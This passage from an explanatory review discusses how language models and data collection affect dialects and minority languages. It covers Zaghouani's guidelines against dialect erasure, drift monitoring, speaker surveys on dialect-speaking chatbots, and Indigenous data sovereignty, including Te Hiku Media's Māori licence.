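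Collecting speech can be quick if a community takes part. In 2018 the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media gathered about 300 hours of recordings in ten days from about 2,500 volunteers, who read phrases aloud. The Swiss collection SDS-200 has 200 hours of dialect speech from about 4,000 people. DeRenzi and colleagues give a rate of more than $100 an hour for African languages. At that rate, 200 hours would cost more than $20,000 and 300 hours more than $30,000. Volunteers lower the cost, but someone still has to organise and check their work.

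Recording a dialect does not automatically produce text in that dialect. SDS-200 pairs its Swiss German recordings with Standard German sentences, so its text contains no Swiss German for a language model to train on. Transcribing the dialect itself would need spelling rules, and a single set of rules would remove the variation in how people write it. Recordings of people reading from a script also contain only the forms in the script.

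Commissioning new writing is expensive. The small language with 10,000 human pages would need about 57,000 more to reach a human share of 43% without detecting and removing machine pages. At 500 words a page and an assumed rate of 10 cents a word, they would cost about $2.9 million. Detection is far cheaper and should usually come first. But the new pages could contain letters, jokes and arguments that the language had never had online, which no filter can supply.

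### Zaghouani's guidelines

Many collection projects now speed up the work with models, which can draft dictionary entries, sort documents and suggest labels for people to check. Models are useful because they complete text in the most probable way, but this also leads them to replace dialect forms with standard ones and irregular spellings with regular ones. Each change may go unnoticed, but the changes add up over a project. Zaghouani calls this the *generator-eraser paradox* and derives twelve guidelines from it.

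| Guideline | What it asks of a project |
|---|---|
| 1. Real data first | Keep human text as the core and synthetic text as a labelled extra |
| 2. Retrieval before generation | Have the model draft from real examples of the dialect |
| 3. Spelling | Keep the original spelling beside any regularised version |
| 4. Prompts | Name the dialect and tell the model not to switch to the standard |
| 5. Human review | Let native speakers and experts check everything before release |
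| 6. Synthetic text | Label it, and test its effect on diversity before training on it repeatedly |
| 7. Diversity monitoring | Track dialect markers from one release to the next |
| 8. Participation | Involve speakers in decisions about scope, labels and release |
| 9. Data sovereignty | Settle ownership, and restrict access where people could come to harm |
| 10. Documentation | Publish the processing steps, prompts and model versions |
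| 11. Drift audits | Look regularly for standard forms that have replaced dialect ones |
| 12. Stewardship | Correct errors and maintain the collection over time |

A project that regularises spelling has to store the original spelling too. For example, a Gulf Arabic word that people write as *chinna* becomes *kinna*, and nobody can recover the original from *kinna* because other words have a real *k* there. A prompt for Tunisian Arabic should state that the future marker is *besh*, not the Standard Arabic *sawfa*.

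The paper reports no experiments, as Zaghouani acknowledges, but it proposes several, such as comparing how fast dialect forms disappear with and without prompts that name the dialect.

Guideline 6 also suggests that large projects consider a cap on synthetic text, with 20% as an example, though the paper does not derive that number. By the earlier formula, if 20% of the text were synthetic, a variant that people use 10% of the time would settle at 9.1%, so the cap would prevent most of the loss. Developers would have to apply the cap within each variety, because the formula's human share is also measured within each variety.

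For the smallest languages, the cap would exclude a great deal of useful text. Idahl and colleagues have 182 times as much translated Maltese as the largest comparable native collection holds. With a 20% cap, a developer starting from that native collection would have to discard about 99.9% of the translations. Models learn a good deal from translated text, so a better compromise may be to train on the translations first and finish with native text, which helped in Indonesian and Tamil. Nobody has counted dialect forms to compare this order with a cap.

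### Checking each release for drift

To monitor diversity, Zaghouani suggests that speakers approve a list of dialect markers and that the project count those markers in every release. This list should differ from any list used to generate synthetic text, because Han's Korean experiments showed that using the same list for both generation and measurement makes a model look far better than it is.

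The project can then compare two releases with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Let *P* be the share of each form in the old release, *Q* its share in the new one, and *M* the average of the two:

divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The sums run over all the forms. The result is 0 if each form is equally common in the releases and 1 if the releases share no forms.

If the project counts only the markers and every marker becomes half as common, their shares relative to each other stay the same, so the divergence is zero despite the loss. The project should instead count, for each marker, the places where a speaker could have used it and how often the standard form appears there.

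The divergence can be small even when a marker becomes much rarer or disappears. If habitual *be* falls from 30% to 15% of the places where it could occur, the divergence is only 0.024. If a word that speakers use 1% of the time disappears, the divergence is 0.005. A project with an alert threshold of 0.01 would catch the first change but miss the second, so it also needs a list of markers that have dropped to zero.

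Monitoring rare markers also takes a lot of text. A word used in 1% of the places where it could appear will be missing from a sample of 100 such places 37% of the time by chance. It takes about 300 places to bring that below 5%. A project with a small collection can't monitor its rarest words release by release, and would do better to have speakers read samples, as Zaghouani's eleventh guideline recommends. Speakers could also notice the loss of a form that nobody had thought to list.

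## Do speakers want models to use their variety, and who decides?

Many speakers want models to understand their variety, but fewer want models to answer in it. Surveys of German dialect speakers and Black Americans both suggest this, although opinions vary within each group. Some Indigenous communities care more about who owns the technology, and some want certain speech kept out of it. Speakers therefore do not always want as much text collected as possible.

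### What speakers ask for

*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects and Low German, conducted in autumn 2023. The table shows the percentage who thought each tool would be useful for their own dialect.

| Tool | Understands dialect | Produces dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |
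| Speech-to-text | 61% (writes Standard German) | 58% (writes dialect) |

Spellcheckers were the least welcome, and 59% of respondents opposed them. Several feared that a spellchecker would replace their local words and spellings with an arbitrary standard version of the dialect. Almost two thirds of respondents also opposed an official spelling. Low German speakers were more open to both ideas, probably because several spelling systems for Low German already exist.

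The researchers recruited volunteers, partly through dialect societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Leaving out these activists hardly changed the ranking. The answers ran only from "not useful" to "useful", so they do not show whether people who rated a tool "not useful" considered it harmful or merely pointless.

South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy, has one tool of the popular kind. Platzgummer and colleagues report that developers responded to local demand by further training Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to turn dialect speech into Standard German text. The share of wrong words fell from 56% to 12%. Such a tool lets people keep speaking dialect where they might otherwise switch, but it adds only standard text to the written record.

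Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which kind of English a model should use in different situations. Most wanted either standard English or a switch that let them choose. Participants preferred standard English for completing emails but were more willing to let a model automatically match their own language in text messages. Few wanted a model that always used African American English (AAE).

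### When a chatbot answers in dialect

In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues tested how people behave with such a chatbot. They recruited 498 speakers of AAE and 487 users of Queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One chatbot offered suggestions in standard English and another in the participant's own variety. Participants chose whether to accept each suggestion.

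AAE speakers accepted slightly more suggestions from the chatbot that used standard English, trusted it more and found it less frustrating. These differences were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but the preference for standard English was clearer (0.44) when participants had to pick one chatbot. Users of Queer slang had no overall preference. The chatbot that used their slang felt more like a person to them, but they also found it more frustrating.

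The participants read phrases that GPT-4 had translated in advance, rather than talking to a live model. At least four of five checkers had recognised each phrase as the intended variety. The statistics also left out the roughly one-fifth of AAE speakers who did not think the chatbot was using AAE successfully. The results may understate the preference for standard English, because those speakers probably found the imitation least convincing.

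Participants' comments suggest several reasons for the preference. One said the AAE chatbot "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another thought it did not know how to speak proper English, which is prejudice against the dialect, not a complaint about a bad imitation. Researchers marked only 1.4% of the AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE chatbot disrespectful, and 15.6% as calling the standard one easy to understand.

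A smaller study had similar results for written replies but not for speech. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 students who regularly used AAE to rate chatbot replies in 100 ready-made conversations. Standard English scored best on every measure, and the replies with the most dialect, which relied heavily on spellings that imitate pronunciation, scored worst. Although the prompts described a middle-aged Black woman, raters noted that most models sounded like a young man. Eight students rated spoken versions, and the chatbot that scored best combined an African American voice with standard English wording. So people may welcome a familiar accent even if they don't want a chatbot to imitate their grammar.

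Sandoval and colleagues had a more favourable result. They gave three models a few real examples of AAE and had them continue the words of Black interviewees and Twitter users. A group of 228 Black Americans judged the results to be as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and did not find them mocking or offensive. The examples may have improved the AAE, but the task was also less presumptuous, because the models were finishing a Black speaker's sentence rather than greeting a stranger in AAE.

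Models still write some dialects badly. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) reports a survey in which 76 speakers judged ten AI-written answers meant to be in Bavarian. They recognised dialect in only five. One answer contained only one dialect word, and another used the Bavarian word for "we" incorrectly.

### Why neither default works for everyone

In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) use sociolinguistics to explain why the choice is difficult. *Standard language ideology* is the widespread but mistaken belief that some varieties, usually those that powerful people use, are better or more complex than others.

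If a model always answers in the standard variety, users may conclude that the standard is the correct way to write. Smith and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT received messages in eight non-standard varieties of English. Its replies contained at least 84% fewer features of the user's variety than the messages did, and over 96% fewer for African American, Jamaican, Scottish and Singaporean English. People may then start to write in the standard because they get better answers that way.

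A model that automatically answers in dialect may produce a caricature. Even a perfect imitation can do harm, because outsiders can use it to pose as members of a group. Smith and colleagues mention Russian misinformation accounts that pretended to be Black Americans. They also describe a "Gen Z" translator built on ChatGPT that often produces African American English, which presents Black Americans' language as youth slang and hides its origins.

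Letting users choose would solve part of this problem, and many of Sandoval and colleagues' respondents wanted that choice. A model could use a dialect when asked and otherwise reply in the standard. But anyone could ask for a dialect, including people who want to mock or impersonate its speakers. Offering the choice also doesn't settle how the model should reply to the many users who never make one. At present a few companies decide how models behave. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is right everywhere, and that the more important question is who has the authority to decide.

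A government may build a national AI model that favours its own official language over English and still treat regional varieties as incorrect.

### Community control of language data

Supporters of *Indigenous data sovereignty* argue that a people's own laws should govern data about them, rather than the laws of the country where the data are stored. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) lists versions of this principle from Australia, Canada and the Sámi nations of northern Europe. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports that some Indigenous communities have asked outsiders not to digitise their language at all.

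Others want to restrict only certain speech. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) uses *productive non-recognition* for cases where a community prefers that software not recognise or record something, for reasons such as privacy, cultural rules or fear of surveillance. This is different from rejecting technology. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) found that most of the speakers consulted welcomed tools for their languages but strongly wanted to help build them.

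The best-known case is Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose volunteers recorded about 300 hours of speech. The community declined to share the recordings with commercial developers because, according to *Power to the People?* (2022), sharing would let companies with no connection to the language shape its future. Instead, Te Hiku built its own speech recognition software and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The licence allows uses that benefit Māori people.

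Te Hiku Media's *The Kaitiakitanga License* argues that making data public mainly helps those with the resources to profit from it, and that most Indigenous people lack those resources. The terms of Te Hiku's transcription service forbid using it to build Māori datasets or language models. This rule protects control of the data and, if people obey it, also keeps the service's machine-made transcripts out of later training data.

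A New Zealand government lab has also adopted the licence. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes it the default for Māori cultural content from the lab, which embeds the licence wording in images, reports and videos so that copies keep it.

*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní (a South American language) and Inuktitut. It finds that some repeat colonial patterns of taking data while others give communities power, and argues that community control is vital to reviving a language. Partnerships with large companies fall between these two kinds. Iceland's government worked with OpenAI, and 40 volunteers helped train GPT-4 in Icelandic. Smith and colleagues note that the model may serve speakers better, but that it is unclear how much those speakers share in the profits. In Nunavut, by contrast, the community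 owns the translations behind Microsoft's Inuktut tool.

Licensing arrangements need someone who can represent a language's speakers. Māori have tribes and broadcasters that can hold a licence, but no organisation can license African American English, which has millions of speakers and is scattered across the public web. Even where such an organisation exists, its members may disagree, and a refusal binds speakers who want chatbots to handle their language better.

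### What withholding text costs

A community that withholds its text also reduces the human share of outside developers' training data. In the earlier example, a small language has 10,000 human pages and 90,000 model-written ones, and a variant that people use 10% of the time settles at 1.5%. If speakers persuaded developers to leave out half of the human pages, the human share would fall from 10% to 5.3% and the variant would settle at about 0.7%.

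The loss is smaller when a community withholds new material that was never online. Outside models stay as they were, so the community gives up an improvement but does not make anything worse. Communities can also use their control to remove bad text, much as an administrator did by deleting almost the whole Greenlandic Wikipedia. If developers dropped all 90,000 model-written pages in the example, the variant would stay at 10%, even with half of the human pages withheld.

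Refusing permission does not always keep a language out of a model. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The post, as quoted in a public request to remove Māori from the model, says that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, used without consent. That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded, so adding their recordings would have increased Whisper's Māori audio by only about a fifth, though carefully labelled speech may be more useful per hour than web audio. The request, *Māori language governance & removal* (mmitchell), proposed retraining the model without Māori, which shows how hard it is to withdraw data once a model has been trained on it.

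A community can train its own models instead, and a speech model needs little data. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a copy of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, describes a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng at the University of Waikato built it from less than eight hours of recordings by one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from the real one, they were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Keegan is discussing guardianship of the voice with Katipa's three tribes rather than releasing it publicly.

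Keegan would like each tribe to have its own language model, which would be much harder than building one Māori model. A University of Waikato report on a Māori model lists the Bible, historic newspapers, parliamentary debates and text from Google Translate among the model's sources. Dividing this small supply by dialect would leave each model with even less. A tribe could start from an open multilingual model and train it further on private text, but that model may already contain Māori text that its makers scraped without permission.

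RNZ's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* describes a proposal by Michael Running Wolf, who works on speech recognition for Native American languages, for a cooperative that would pay communities for their data. This could give developers more human text while communities kept some control, but payment alone would not satisfy people who object to certain uses.

### What counts as preserving a variety that changes?

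All living varieties change, so keeping every form at its present frequency would be a strange goal. A model that wrote only the AAE of 2022 would become outdated. Zaghouani's checks for drift compare each release of a collection with the one before, so they would flag a word whether speakers had stopped using it or a model had replaced it.

For some people, preserving a variety means keeping its distinct forms available. Māori dialects differ in small ways, such as *tupuna* and *tipuna* for "ancestor", and chatbots write the standardised Māori that schools teach. Keegan told 1News' *What is real?* (2025) that enough recordings could make it possible to revive a way of speaking. A revived voice could teach learners, but it would not by itself show that people were using the dialect again.

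Others care most about whether people go on using the variety. In the German survey, 54% thought that more dialect technology would make their dialect more attractive to younger people, and 31% said they would use it more often. These are predictions about hypothetical tools, and people often misjudge their future behaviour. Still, the answers suggest that a voice assistant that understands dialect and answers in Standard German could do more to keep a dialect in use than a chatbot that writes in it.

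Some convergence can serve speakers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the traditional arguments that a standard helps strangers understand each other, simplifies administration and gives people access to education. They reply that these benefits have been uneven and have often come with stigma for people who don't speak the standard. They also think translation software makes a single shared variety less necessary. But they accept that some communities choose to standardise, sometimes to revive a language.

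The case for convergence is probably strongest for spelling. If Swiss German speakers agreed on one spelling of "small" instead of five, that spelling would appear more often in training data, and no one would have to change how they pronounce the word. But speakers would lose a way of showing in writing where they come from, and the German survey suggests that many would not accept this. The case is weaker for grammar and vocabulary, where a shared form would replace something people say.

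It also matters whether speakers choose the change. When a Low German association adopts a common spelling, its members can debate and reverse the decision, but someone who drops a dialect word because a spellchecker keeps underlining it has had much less say.

Communities can also restrict this choice. Platzgummer and colleagues warn that community reviewers may start to police what counts as "authentic" speech. A fixed list of approved dialect markers could have the same effect if young speakers' new forms are treated as mistakes. Updating the list from recent recordings would avoid counting changes speakers made themselves as losses. But the updated list would also include forms that speakers picked up from their writing assistants, and researchers still have no reliable way to tell the two apart.
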